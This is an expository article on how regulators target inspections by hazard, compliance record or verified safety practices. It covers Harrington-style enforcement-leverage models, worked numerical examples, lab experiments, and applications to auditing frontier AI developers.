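# Risk-based and incentive-based inspection of AI developers

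## What risk-based and incentive-based inspection mean

Regulators of factories, workplaces and hazardous activities seldom have enough inspectors to examine every firm closely, so they have to choose where to look. Under risk-based inspection, a regulator sends its inspectors where it expects the most harm, or where it expects a visit to avert the most harm. Under incentive-based inspection, the regulator also announces that a firm's conduct will raise or lower the scrutiny it receives later. Most experience with both comes from environmental and workplace regulation. Writers on AI governance have more recently proposed audits and site investigations for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

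### The regulator's problem

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, illustrates the shortage. According to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*, the agency and its state partners have about 1,850 inspectors for 130 million workers at more than 8 million worksites, and federal staff carried out 34,696 inspections in fiscal year 2024. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that OSHA and its partners inspect under 1 percent of workplaces. The AFL-CIO, the US union federation, counts 1,651 inspectors for 12 million workplaces and estimates that federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit each workplace once, up from 84 years in 1991 (EHS Today, *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*). The union campaigns for more enforcement, and its count of workplaces is about 50 percent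 larger than OSHA's. On either count, a typical employer can expect no inspection this decade.

Fines are too small to make up for how rarely inspectors visit. In the same union figures, the average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal year 2025, and the median federal penalty after a worker's death was $16,550. Pollution fines were also small in the 1990s. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen, 1998) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) median administrative fine in 1995 was $5,000 to $10,000, and the average was $34,000.

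### The basic deterrence rule

Economic analysis of enforcement, which goes back to Gary Becker's work of 1968, starts from a firm that cares only about money. Let *c* be what the firm would spend in a year to comply, *p* the chance of an inspection in that year, and *F* the fine for a violation. The firm complies when

*p* × *F* ≥ *c*

The rule in this form assumes that an inspector who visits always finds the violation, and that the firm loses nothing but the fine.

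Suppose that 100 firms would each have to spend $20,000 a year to comply, and that the law caps the fine at $100,000. A firm then complies only if its chance of inspection is at least 20 percent. The regulator can carry out five inspections a year. If it spreads them evenly, each firm faces a 5 percent chance of inspection and an expected fine of $5,000, so none complies. At that rate of inspection, the fine would have to be $400,000 for firms to comply. If the regulator instead announces that it will draw all five inspections from a group of 25 firms, each firm in the group faces a 20 percent chance and complies. The other 75 know they won't be inspected, so they don't comply.

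If the regulator picks the 25 firms by conduct, firms outside the group have a reason to behave well so that they stay out. Economists call the resulting extra compliance enforcement leverage. Picking by region gives firms no such reason, because their behavior doesn't affect whether they are picked. To pick by conduct, the regulator must also check how firms outside the group behave, which uses up some of its inspections.

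In Becker's model, the right fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection, so the fine should rise as detection becomes less likely. A violation that does $50,000 of damage and has a 1 percent chance of discovery would call for a fine of $5 million. Actual fines are far lower. At a 1 percent chance of inspection, OSHA's average penalty for a serious violation has an expected cost of about $47 a year, and by the basic rule hardly any employer would spend money on safety to avoid it.

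Many firms comply anyway. Cohen cites an average compliance rate of 75 percent in the US pulp and paper industry between 1982 and 1985, though he also reports a 1979 government audit that found only 200 of 921 pollution sources officially listed as compliant deserved that status. He lists several possible reasons for compliance. Managers may overestimate the chance of an inspection, as small producers of hazardous waste did in one survey. Customers and investors may punish a polluter more heavily than the regulator does, and some managers think they ought to obey the law. Alm and Shimshack, in *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, conclude that enforcement is an important deterrent but does not fully explain firms' behaviour. Inspection is still necessary, and Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, describes environmental laws without monitoring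 and enforcement as "largely nonbinding guidance".

### Three grounds for varying audit intensity

An audit is a structured examination, by the regulator or a third-party auditor, of a firm's claims, records, systems or practices. Its intensity depends on how often it happens and how deep it goes, including how much access the auditor gets. A regulator can vary that intensity according to the hazard of the activity, the firm's record of violations, or its verified adoption of safety practices.

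All three grounds appear together in Article 23 of the European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU* (2010), on industrial emissions. Under the 2010 text, national authorities must assess each installation's risk using at least three criteria: its potential and actual impacts on health and the environment, its record of complying with its permit, and its operator's participation in the EU's voluntary Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS). The assessment determines the maximum time between site visits, which is one year for the riskiest installations and three years for the least risky. If inspectors find an important breach, they must return within six months. Ireland has written the same three criteria into its *Environmental Protection Agency Act 1992*.

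Hazard means what could go wrong even at a well-run firm. At a chemical plant, it depends on the emissions, the surroundings and the risk of accidents. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the capability of its models, since a model that can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon can do more damage than one that cannot. Capability is hard to measure in a statute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models based on the amount of computation used to train them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released that same month, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They would prefer to regulate companies based on their total spending on research or computing,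 and to focus much of the regulation on company procedures.

A firm's record is easier to use, because the agency already holds the files. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces that had reported high injury rates two years before and randomly chose some of them for inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the following five years, a fall of 9 percent. It also estimated that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would reduce injuries most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. These gains are estimated from past data, and nobody has yet tried the new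 targeting in the field. Much of the improvement may not need machine learning. The blog Conversable Economist points out that a single bad year is often bad luck, and that ranking workplaces by four years of injuries would have averted 1.9 times as many injuries as the actual programme, compared with 2.1 or 2.2 times for the machine-learning methods.

Records also leave out problems that nobody wrote down. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* that targeting by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that had high injury rates but complied fully. It also missed firms that under-reported injuries or whose hazards had not yet hurt anyone badly. An AI developer's clean record could likewise reflect under-reporting or dangers that have not yet caused serious harm.

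The third ground is verified adoption. A safety practice is anything a firm does to prevent harm, and its adoption is verified when someone other than the firm has checked it. The firm's reward is inspection relief, meaning less frequent or less thorough audits. A firm can change its practices, unlike its record, before anything has gone wrong, so a regulator might hope to spread good practices by promising relief for them. This ground is also the most open to symbolic adoption, where a firm acquires the documents and outward form of a practice without the conduct that makes it work. A regulator that relies on verified adoption has to worry about whether the promise of fewer inspections spreads the practices and whether firms that have earned relief continue to obey the law.

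A voluntary practice can also become mandatory. EMAS participants run an environmental management system and publish a yearly statement about it. According to *Requirements for environmental management systems in accordance with IED & EMAS* (2025), the revised directive, in effect since August 2024, makes such a system mandatory for the installations it covers. Once every operator must have one, inspectors can learn little about who is careful from whether the system exists, and have to judge by its quality or by outside checks on it.

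Inspecting by hazard and inspecting by adoption of safety practices can lead auditors to different companies. Suppose one AI developer has the most dangerous model in the industry and the most thorough safety practices, all checked by outsiders, while another has a weaker model and hardly any practices. Auditors would focus on the first company if they went by hazard and on the second if they went by adoption. Now suppose the regulator uses hazard to set a baseline of eight weeks of audit a year for the first company and two for the second, then halves the baseline for verified adoption and doubles it for lack of adoption. Both companies end up with four weeks, but the first has more to lose by dropping its practices than the second has to gain by adopting them. The first would go up to sixteen weeks, a difference of twelve, while the second would go down to one, a difference of three. A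 firm's incentive depends on the difference between the scrutiny it faces with the practices and without them, not on how its scrutiny compares with that of other firms.

Record and adoption can also conflict. Reporting incidents promptly is a safety practice, but a developer that reports every incident will have a longer record of incidents than one that reports none. A regulator that ranks developers by these records will therefore penalise the reporting it wants to encourage.

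### Practices, outcomes and deterrence

Some rules govern outcomes and others govern practices. The emission limits under the EU directive are outcome rules, because they apply where the emissions leave the installation and the authority may not prescribe a technique for meeting them. Several standards on OSHA's list of the most frequently violated, such as those on fall-protection training and respiratory protection, are practice rules, because an employer can break them without anyone getting hurt. An outcome rule lets the firm choose the cheapest method, but it only works if someone can measure the outcome. An inspector can check a practice before any harm occurs, but the practice may not prevent that harm.

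The worst AI outcomes are too rare for inspectors to assess a developer by looking for them. SB 1047 defined "critical harms" as certain events with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and an inspector who finds no such event at a developer learns almost nothing. Tests for dangerous capabilities are a partial substitute, though their limits are disputed. Oversight of AI developers therefore tends to focus on their practices, and the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans as well as to take reasonable care.

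Rules about developers' practices can be more or less specific. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad principle, such as that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. This recommendation rests on contestable assumptions, including that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and the paper acknowledges that a reader who rejects those assumptions might prefer more rules. Broad principles also weaken the promise of inspection relief, because a developer cannot know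 in advance exactly what will earn it fewer audits.

Inspections can also change behaviour in two ways, which Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the EPA, calls specific and general deterrence. Specific deterrence is the effect on the firm that is inspected or penalised, and general deterrence is the effect on other firms. The 9 percent fall in injuries at OSHA's randomly chosen workplaces measures specific deterrence. If the workplaces that weren't chosen also became more careful because inspectors were active, the comparison would understate the programme's effect. General deterrence requires other firms to hear about enforcement, and for this reason Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggest that supervisors of AI developers might publicly name those that break the rules. A regulator that grants relief gives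 up some specific deterrence at the firms it stops visiting, and has to hope that general deterrence, or the fear of losing the relief, keeps them compliant.

### Frontier developers and their safety practices

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best available. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models from scratch or significantly extend their capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten of them in the United States in 2025.

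There are so few firms that a regulator could visit every one of them every year. It would instead be short of people with the skills to understand what they see, and of access to confidential material. Brundage and colleagues therefore define intensity by depth, using four AI Assurance Levels. These range from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, the lowest level matched the best existing practice, and the top two were not yet feasible. Relief for a frontier developer might therefore mean shallower audits rather than less frequent ones.

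Schuett and colleagues go through nine practices that a regulator might require, and most of them translate into plain questions. Does the developer have a plan for tightening its precautions as its models grow more capable? Many of the answers would stand in its safety framework, the published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Does it test models for dangerous abilities, and pay people to try to make them misbehave? Does it guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy? The list also includes:

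- sharing information about models with governments and others
- giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities
- marking AI-generated material
- watching for misuse and stopping it
- controlling what goes into the training data
- doing research on the risks of AI

An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a developer has a channel for vulnerability reports, but it is much harder to determine whether the developer's tests would have caught a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so a developer may keep its relief from inspection on the basis of a system it has since changed.

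### Kinds of evidence

Formal theory can show what a firm motivated by money would do under a given inspection scheme, and which assumptions that result needs, but not whether real managers reason that way. Laboratory experiments test the same schemes on people who play for real money. They isolate the effect of the rule, but the stakes are small and there is no actual factory. Enforcement records cover real firms over many years. However, inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms mixes the effect of the visit with the reason for it. Random assignment, as in OSHA's programme, removes that problem where an agency is willing to use it. Evaluations of programmes that offered relief provide the most direct evidence, but firms volunteered for many of these programmes, and the volunteers may have been safer to begin with. For AI developers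 there are mostly proposals and models, and an industry of five to ten American firms will never yield statistics like those Johnson and colleagues drew from tens of thousands of workplaces.

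## The theory of earning fewer inspections

The basic deterrence rule predicts that firms will break the law where inspections are rare and fines are small, yet many firms comply anyway. In a 1988 article, *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, the economist Winston Harrington argued that such a firm may obey the law this year because of how the regulator will treat it next year. Most later theory about earning fewer inspections builds on his model.

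Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, repeats one of the figures behind the puzzle. In an average year, Connecticut's regulators knew of about 800 violations but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, averaging $221. But compliance may have been lower than it looked. Heyes cites a 1979 government estimate that only 3 percent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were, a much bleaker figure than Cohen's. Another early study, by the White House Council on Environmental Quality, found that 65 percent of industrial sources violated their air pollution limits, but only 11 percent of the time. Harrington's model produces firms roughly like these, which obey in some periods and violate in others.

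### Harrington's two groups

The regulator in the model can't raise fines as far as the basic rule would require. Statutes often cap them, a severe penalty that hardly anyone ever pays can look arbitrary, and no firm can pay more than it owns. Some large companies lower that last limit further, according to research that Heyes cites, by putting their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. The regulator can still choose whom to inspect, so it divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group and inspects the strict group more often. Firms move between the groups by fixed rules:

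- If an inspector catches a firm in the lenient group violating, the firm moves to the strict group for the next period.
- If a firm in the strict group passes an inspection, it returns to the lenient group, either always or with some chance that the regulator has set in advance.
- If a firm in the strict group fails an inspection, it pays a fine and stays there.
- If nobody inspects a firm, it stays where it is.

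Deterrence is strongest when violations bring no fine in the lenient group and the largest fine the law allows in the strict group, because a wider gap between the groups makes it more valuable to get out of the strict one.

In the model, inspections always reveal the truth, all firms are alike, and the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Each firm knows the rules and tries to minimize its long-run costs. It gives next year's costs slightly less weight than today's by multiplying them by a discount factor δ. With a δ of 0.9, a cost of 10 next year counts as much as 9 now.

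A firm then has four possible strategies: comply in both groups, comply in neither, comply only in the strict group, or comply only in the lenient group. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that no firm would choose to comply only in the lenient group. Firms with low compliance costs do best to comply in both groups, firms with high costs in neither, and firms in between only in the strict group.

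Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances of an inspection in the lenient and strict groups, *F* the fine in the strict group, and *u* the chance that a clean inspection leads to release. If the lenient group carries no fine, a firm with compliance cost *c* complies in the strict group when

*c* ≤ *p*₂ × *F* × [1 + (δ × *u* × *p*₂) / (1 − δ + δ × *p*₁)]

Without the term in square brackets, this is the basic deterrence rule. The fraction in that term measures enforcement leverage. It grows with the chance that good behaviour leads to release, and it shrinks as inspections in the lenient group become more frequent, because a firm that will soon be caught again gains less from release.

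### Example A: a reward of tolerated violation

In a hypothetical example, compliance costs a firm 10 a year, the fine is 20 and the discount factor is 0.9. Inspectors visit a firm in the lenient group with probability 0.2 and impose no fine. In the strict group the probability is 0.4, and a clean inspection always moves the firm to the lenient group. The expected fine in the strict group is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than the compliance cost of 10, so under the basic rule the firm would be expected to violate.

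Let *L* be the discounted total of everything the firm will pay, now and later, if it starts in the lenient group, and let *S* be the same total if it starts in the strict group. For a firm that complies only in the strict group,

*L* = 0.9 × (0.8 × *L* + 0.2 × *S*)

*S* = 10 + 0.9 × (0.4 × *L* + 0.6 × *S*)

The solution is *L* = 28.125 and *S* = 43.75, so getting out of the strict group is worth about 15.6 to the firm. Complying there for a year saves the firm an expected fine of 8 and gives it a 40 percent chance of release, which is worth about 5.6 after discounting. The total of about 13.6 exceeds the compliance cost of 10, so the firm complies. In the lenient group, complying would only spare it a 20 percent chance of demotion, which is worth about 2.8, so it violates.

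By the formula above, the firm would comply in the strict group at any cost up to about 18.3. If inspectors visited that group with a chance of 0.5, the limit would rise to about 26, which is more than the fine of 20. A firm with a compliance cost of 25 would then comply for the prospect of release, though it would not comply just to avoid the fine, even if a fine of 20 were certain. The model predicts a sudden switch at these limits. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the game in a laboratory and found that people's behaviour changed less sharply.

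Over many years the firm spends two-thirds of its time in the lenient group and one-third in the strict group, so it complies a third of the time. Its average chance of inspection is about 0.27. If inspectors visited every firm at that rate and always imposed the fine, the expected fine would be 5.3 and no firm would comply. The firm never pays a fine, because it violates only in the lenient group, where violations aren't fined. An outside observer would see a regulator that punishes none of the violations it finds and a firm that still complies some of the time, as in Harrington's puzzle.

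In this example, the reward for a clean inspection is a period in which the firm can break the law without penalty. A regulator may be able to tolerate this if the violation is an occasional excess of smoke, but nobody would want an AI scheme in which a developer earns the right to skip its tests for dangerous capabilities.

### How many inspections the design saves

Example A does better than uniform inspection but worse than a cruder scheme, in which the regulator permanently watches a third of firms, with a 0.5 chance of inspection each, and ignores the rest. A third of the industry would then comply, as before, at an average chance of inspection of only 0.17. Harrington's regulator has to choose its numbers more carefully to do better than this.

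Friesen's design saves even more inspections. The regulator never inspects the lenient group and moves firms at random into the strict group, which they can leave only by passing an inspection. She reasons that a firm in the strict group decides whether to comply by comparing how long it expects to stay in each group, and the regulator's compliance target already fixes those lengths. Inspecting the lenient group would therefore use up inspectors' time without adding deterrence. The table applies the designs to the costs of example A, with one-third compliance in each case.

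| Design | Chance of inspection, lenient group | Chance of inspection, strict group | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Permanent watched group | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Harrington's rules with the best settings | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Friesen's random entry | 0 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

With Harrington's best settings, only about one in four clean inspections gets a firm released from the strict group. Friesen's design randomly moves about one in eight firms in the lenient group to the strict group each year.

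A serious drawback of random entry is that a firm in the lenient group has no reason to comply, because it can do nothing to stay there. Friesen also shows that random entry stops working when compliance is expensive or when the regulator wants firms to comply most of the time. Harrington's rules still work in some of those cases. In example A, the regulator could release a firm from the strict group after only one clean inspection in four, without changing the chances of inspection. The firm would then spend two-thirds of its time in the strict group and still comply there, but only just, since the highest cost at which it complies falls from 18.3 to 10.6.

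If the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time, neither design saves any inspections. A firm that always complies never pays a fine, so in these models it gains nothing by leaving the strict group. A regulator that wants well-behaved firms to keep complying after it relaxes its scrutiny therefore needs the strict group to have some other drawback that a compliant firm would dislike.

### Example B: a reward of fewer audits

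Audits can serve as the missing penalty because they take engineers' and managers' time, interrupt work, and may expose secrets. In this second illustration, each audit costs the firm 50, whatever the auditor finds. Compliance still costs 10 a year and the discount factor is still 0.9, but the fine of 20 now applies in both groups. The chance of an audit is 0.2 in the lenient group and 0.8 in the strict one, and a firm in the strict group always leaves it after a clean audit.

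In the lenient group, a firm that always complies pays 10 a year for compliance and an average of 10 a year for audits, for a discounted total of 200. If it starts in the strict group, the total is about 236.6, so demotion costs it 36.6 even though it obeys the law in both groups. A lapse in the lenient group would save the firm 10, but it would bring an expected fine of 4 and a 20 percent chance of demotion, which has an expected cost of about 6.6 after discounting. The lapse would therefore cost about 10.6 to save 10, so the firm complies.

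The margin is thin, because the firm violates in the lenient group once an audit costs it less than about 45.6. At an audit cost of 40, for example, it complies only in the strict group, where it spends a fifth of its time. In general, fewer inspections reward a law-abiding firm only if inspections are burdensome. A regulator that makes its audits quick and painless, as it normally should, also makes relief from them less valuable.

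Raising the fine in the strict group would not help, because a firm that complies there never pays it. Cutting the chance of an audit in the lenient group from 0.2 to 0.1 would not help either. The firm would have more to lose from demotion, but the regulator would be half as likely to notice a lapse, and an audit would have to cost about 104 to keep the firm compliant. When a regulator relies on audits to find lapses, any reduction in audits also makes lapses less likely to be caught.

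Example B saves inspections. If the regulator treated both groups the same, it would have to audit every firm with a probability of 0.5 to get full compliance, whereas here 0.2 is enough. However, this requires an audit to cost the firm nearly five times as much as a year's compliance. If a developer's safety practices cost it far more each year than hosting auditors does, which seems likely for practices such as securing model weights against skilled thieves, relief from audits will offset only a small part of that cost. Fines, legal duties or customers would have to supply the rest of the incentive.

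### Firms with different or unknown costs

In both examples, all firms are alike and the regulator knows their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, a paper that borrows Harrington's title, argues that Harrington's results depend heavily on these two assumptions and may not hold without them. For example, when costs differ, imposing no fine in the lenient group is not always best, because the best fine there depends on how costs are distributed across firms.

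Example A shows why. The lenient group has no fine, so every firm there violates, including those that could comply for almost nothing. If the regulator applied the fine of 20 in both groups, the expected fine in the lenient group would be 4, and all firms with compliance costs below 4 would comply all the time. But release from the strict group would be worth less, so the highest cost at which a firm complies there would fall from 18.3 to about 13.1. The regulator would gain full compliance from the firms with the lowest costs and lose the occasional compliance of some firms with higher costs. It can't tell whether the change is an improvement without knowing how many firms of each kind there are.

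Harford and Harrington objected in 1991 that the scheme wastes money even when firms are alike. At any moment some firms are controlling their pollution fully while others with the same costs are not controlling it at all. Each further cut in pollution usually costs more than the one before, so it would be cheaper for every firm to cut by a moderate amount. Friesen reports that this may make social welfare lower than under uniform inspection. But when Harford and Harrington let the regulator choose the pollution standard as well as the inspection rules, they found that two groups with an adjusted standard often cost less in total than uniform enforcement. Garvie and Keeler (1994), in *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice*, report from the same work that a regulator that cares about what firms spend on pollution control will probably want to impose the maximum fine all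 the time. That would rule out the original model's free first offence, which another of the main objections also undermines.

Garvie and Keeler also drop the assumption that fines cost nothing to impose. Their regulator has to pay for both monitoring and pursuing violators, through negotiation or the courts, from a limited budget. It does best to make frequent contact and tolerate some violations when monitoring is cheap and legal powers are weak, and to visit less and prosecute hard when monitoring is expensive and penalties are strong. By this reasoning, a regulator that plans to make few visits to AI developers because they are expensive to monitor should first make sure it has strong sanctions.

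### A fixed number of inspectors

In Harrington's model, a firm's chance of inspection stays the same however many other firms are in its group. A hundred firms like the one in example A would need 27 inspections in an average year, but 40 if they were all in the strict group at once. A real agency has a fixed staff, so *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity* (Liu and Neilson, 2013) models a regulator that carries out the same number of inspections every year, ranks the inspected firms by their emissions, and puts the highest emitters in the group it inspects more often.

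Each firm then has to worry about how it compares with the others as well as about its own record, which adds to the regulator's leverage. In simulations, the regulator does best when it gives about two-thirds of its inspections to the targeted firms. Schemes with poorly chosen numbers can still do better than uniform inspection, which matters because no agency will know the ideal ones.

A ranking suits an industry with thousands of polluters better than one with five to ten frontier developers. One developer will always rank last, even if all of them are careful, and others will escape the extra scrutiny even if none is careful. A developer might also improve its position by drawing attention to a rival's failings. Competition helps only if emissions, or the equivalent measure for AI developers, are easy to compare across firms.

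### Bargains across sites

Harrington's regulator offers leniency now in return for later compliance, whereas *Regulatory Dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) describes a regulator that overlooks violations in one place in return for compliance in another. In a simple example from Heyes's survey, a company has two plants, each of which would cost 15 to bring into compliance, and the maximum fine is 10 per plant. If the regulator punishes every violation, the company violates at both plants and pays 20 in fines. If the regulator offers to overlook one plant in return for compliance at the other, the company accepts, because it then pays only 15 to comply and no fines. The deal raises the compliance rate from zero to a half.

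The same offer does harm when the company's costs are low. If compliance would cost only 8 at each plant, the company would have complied at both without the deal, but the deal lets it comply at only one. The regulator usually doesn't know whether a company's costs are high or low. If compliance costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the benefit of offering the deal is largest when the fine is a quarter of that maximum and falls to zero when the fine reaches half of it.

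Outsiders who enforce the law themselves can undermine both kinds of leniency. In the United States, environmental groups can sue polluters directly. Heyes observes that such lawsuits would help a regulator that inspects at random, but may lower compliance when the regulator has been tolerating violations strategically. A firm has less reason to earn the regulator's leniency if a private group can sue it anyway.

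### Firms that disclose, and firms that hide

A regulator might also be more lenient with firms that report their own violations. Stafford's *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (2008) adds this possibility to Harrington's model. In her version, firms can break the law deliberately, by not controlling pollution, or by accident, as when a tank leaks. They learn of an accident only if they pay to check their own operations. A firm in the strict group can return to the lenient one by passing an inspection or by disclosing and repairing an accidental violation. In her numerical example, a firm returns 80 percent of the time after a disclosure but only 20 percent of the time after a clean inspection.

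The reward leads more firms to check themselves, and so to repair damage that they would otherwise have missed. It can either increase or reduce deliberate violations. Some firms in the strict group stop controlling pollution because disclosing an accident is a cheaper way to leave the group. Some firms in the lenient group also stop, because demotion no longer deters them when they can return easily. Others begin to control their pollution as well as check for accidents, since disclosure brings no reward if an inspector finds a deliberate violation in the same period. Each of these changes occurs only within a narrow range of costs, but Stafford notes that many firms might fall within such a range. None of the policy changes she considers, including higher fines and more inspections, has purely good effects.

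Firms in her lenient group disclose only if disclosure carries no fine, because they have no further relief to gain. A scheme that rewarded AI developers for reporting incidents would have the same weakness. It would encourage developers under close scrutiny to report, but give those that had already earned relief a reason to stay quiet. A regulator could avoid this by making prompt reporting a condition of keeping relief and imposing a heavy penalty for any incident it discovers by other means.

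Other firms invest in making violations harder to find. A plant can set up clean areas for inspectors to sample, or buy the surrounding land so that monitoring equipment has to stay further away. In Heyes's 1993 model of this behaviour, more frequent inspections encourage firms to hide more, and the extra concealment can outweigh the extra visits. More thorough inspections discourage concealment, assuming that spending on it achieves less against a thorough inspector. The model therefore supports rarer but deeper inspections. For frontier developers, this is an argument for granting relief by spacing deep audits further apart rather than by making audits shallower. But developers can change their systems quickly between audits, which weighs against long gaps.

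### Lighter monitoring in exchange for cleaner technology

In all these models, firms earn relief by obeying the law or reporting their own violations. *Regulatory Dealing* (2014), by the economists Jessica Coria and Clara Villegas-Palacio, instead studies relief for adopting a technology, which is the closest formal match to inspection relief for verified safety practices. In its model, firms face an emissions tax and can adopt a new technology that makes pollution cheaper to reduce. The regulator offers adopters a lower chance of being monitored so that the technology spreads faster and total emissions fall.

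Villegas-Palacio and Coria, in *On the interaction between imperfect compliance and technology adoption*, find that under a uniform emissions tax, the rate of technology adoption doesn't depend on how strictly the regulator enforces the tax, as long as it treats all firms alike. (Under tradable permits, stricter enforcement can speed adoption.) To influence adoption under a tax, the regulator has to treat adopters and non-adopters differently. An earlier working paper, *Targeted Enforcement and Aggregate Emissions With Uniform Emission Taxes* (2010), concludes that the regulator can monitor adopters less, monitor non-adopters more, or do both.

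Coria and Villegas-Palacio found, both in their theory and in laboratory experiments, that firms that adopt better technology may violate more once the regulator monitors them less. Total emissions can still fall because more firms have the technology. Coria and Villegas-Palacio regard the extra violations as part of a sensible overall strategy.

Whether the deal is worthwhile depends on how many firms it persuades to adopt the new technology and how much adopters then let their emissions rise. Suppose each of 100 firms emits 10 tonnes with the old technology and 6 with the new one. Without a deal, 30 firms adopt and total emissions are 880 tonnes. With a deal, 60 adopt. If adopters kept emitting 6 tonnes each, the total would fall to 760, but if each emitted 8 tonnes, it would still be 880. Such increases matter more than they may seem because the 30 firms that would have adopted anyway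 also receive relief and may increase their emissions too.

Such a bargain is less risky under an emissions tax than under a safety rule. In the usual economic model of an emissions tax, a firm reduces its pollution until a further cut would cost more than the tax, and then decides how much of the remainder to declare. A firm that expects less monitoring declares less, but it doesn't necessarily pollute more, so the extra violations may consist mainly of unpaid tax. But if an AI developer breaks a safety rule by skipping a test or leaving its model weights poorly guarded, the violation is itself the danger that the rule was meant to prevent.

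Coria and Zhang (2015), in *The Harrington Paradox Squared*, combine relief for adopting cleaner technology with relief for a good compliance record. In their model, the regulator assigns firms to groups based on both. They find that this would spread the technology and strengthen deterrence, because cleaner firms pollute and violate less, and more firms would become cleaner. This is more encouraging than the result from *Regulatory Dealing*, where adopters may violate more. Technology that makes compliance cheaper gives firms less reason to violate, but lighter monitoring makes them less afraid of being caught, and which effect is stronger can vary from case to case.

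For AI, the hopeful result would apply best to practices that make a developer's other duties easier. For instance, a system that automatically records every test of a model might make honest reporting cheaper. A practice such as paying outsiders to try to make a model misbehave doesn't lower the cost of obeying any other rule, so the savings from fewer inspections have to cover its whole cost. The developer will then be tempted to cut it back as soon as the auditors visit less.

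Cleaner technology is also easier to verify than most AI safety practices. An inspector can see whether a plant has installed a filter, and the filter will probably still be there a year later, though somebody may have switched it off. A testing programme depends on people repeating it properly for each new model, so a regulator that grants relief for such a programme has to keep checking it.

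## Experiments in the laboratory and in the field

The theory that firms will comply to earn fewer inspections assumes that managers weigh what they save by not complying this year against the scrutiny they will face next year. Economists have tested this assumption in experiments where students play the part of a firm for small sums of money. Other researchers have measured how inspections affect real workplaces by studying regulators that chose whom to inspect by lottery.

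### Students in Harrington's two groups

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 undergraduates at Purdue University play Harrington's game on computers. In each round, a student either paid a fixed cost to comply or violated. Students in the lenient group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, and those in the strict group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. A student in the strict group who passed an inspection had either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of moving to the lenient group, depending on the version of the game. After each round, the game had a 90 percent chance of continuing, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

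The best test of leverage comes when compliance costs 200. The expected fine in the strict group is then 150, so a student who thinks only about the current round will violate. A student who looks ahead will comply if release is likely and violate if it is not. The table gives violation rates in the strict group.

| Compliance cost | Chance of release after a clean inspection | Predicted violation rate | Observed violation rate |
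|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |

When compliance cost 200, Harrington's model predicted that a better chance of release would cut violations from 100 percent to zero. Violations actually fell from 49 percent to 37 percent, or from 47 to 29 percent once the students had some practice. Leverage therefore worked in the predicted direction, but much more weakly. When compliance cost 375, violating was always the better choice, yet students still complied slightly more often if compliance offered a good chance of release.

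Students in the lenient group broke the rules between 73 and 93 percent of the time when doing so was profitable. Most of them took advantage of their good standing, as the model predicts.

The missing sharpness did not come from a few saints and a few crooks. Every student violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15 percent of the time. Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. The chance that a person picks strategy *i* is

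exp(*U*ᵢ / μ) / Σⱼ exp(*U*ⱼ / μ)

where *U*ᵢ is what the strategy earns over the whole game, the sum runs over all the available strategies, and μ measures how error-prone people are. When μ is close to zero, people nearly always choose the best strategy, and when it is very large they choose at random. The value that fits the data best is 976. Take the case where compliance costs 100 and the chance of release is 10 percent. Complying only in the strict group earns about 3,125, complying everywhere earns 3,000 and never complying earns 2,500. The formula gives a 22 percent chance of never complying, which equals the violation rate that the experimenters saw. Students made fewer errors as they gained experience, and Cason and Gangadharan found no sign that dislike of risk explained the results.

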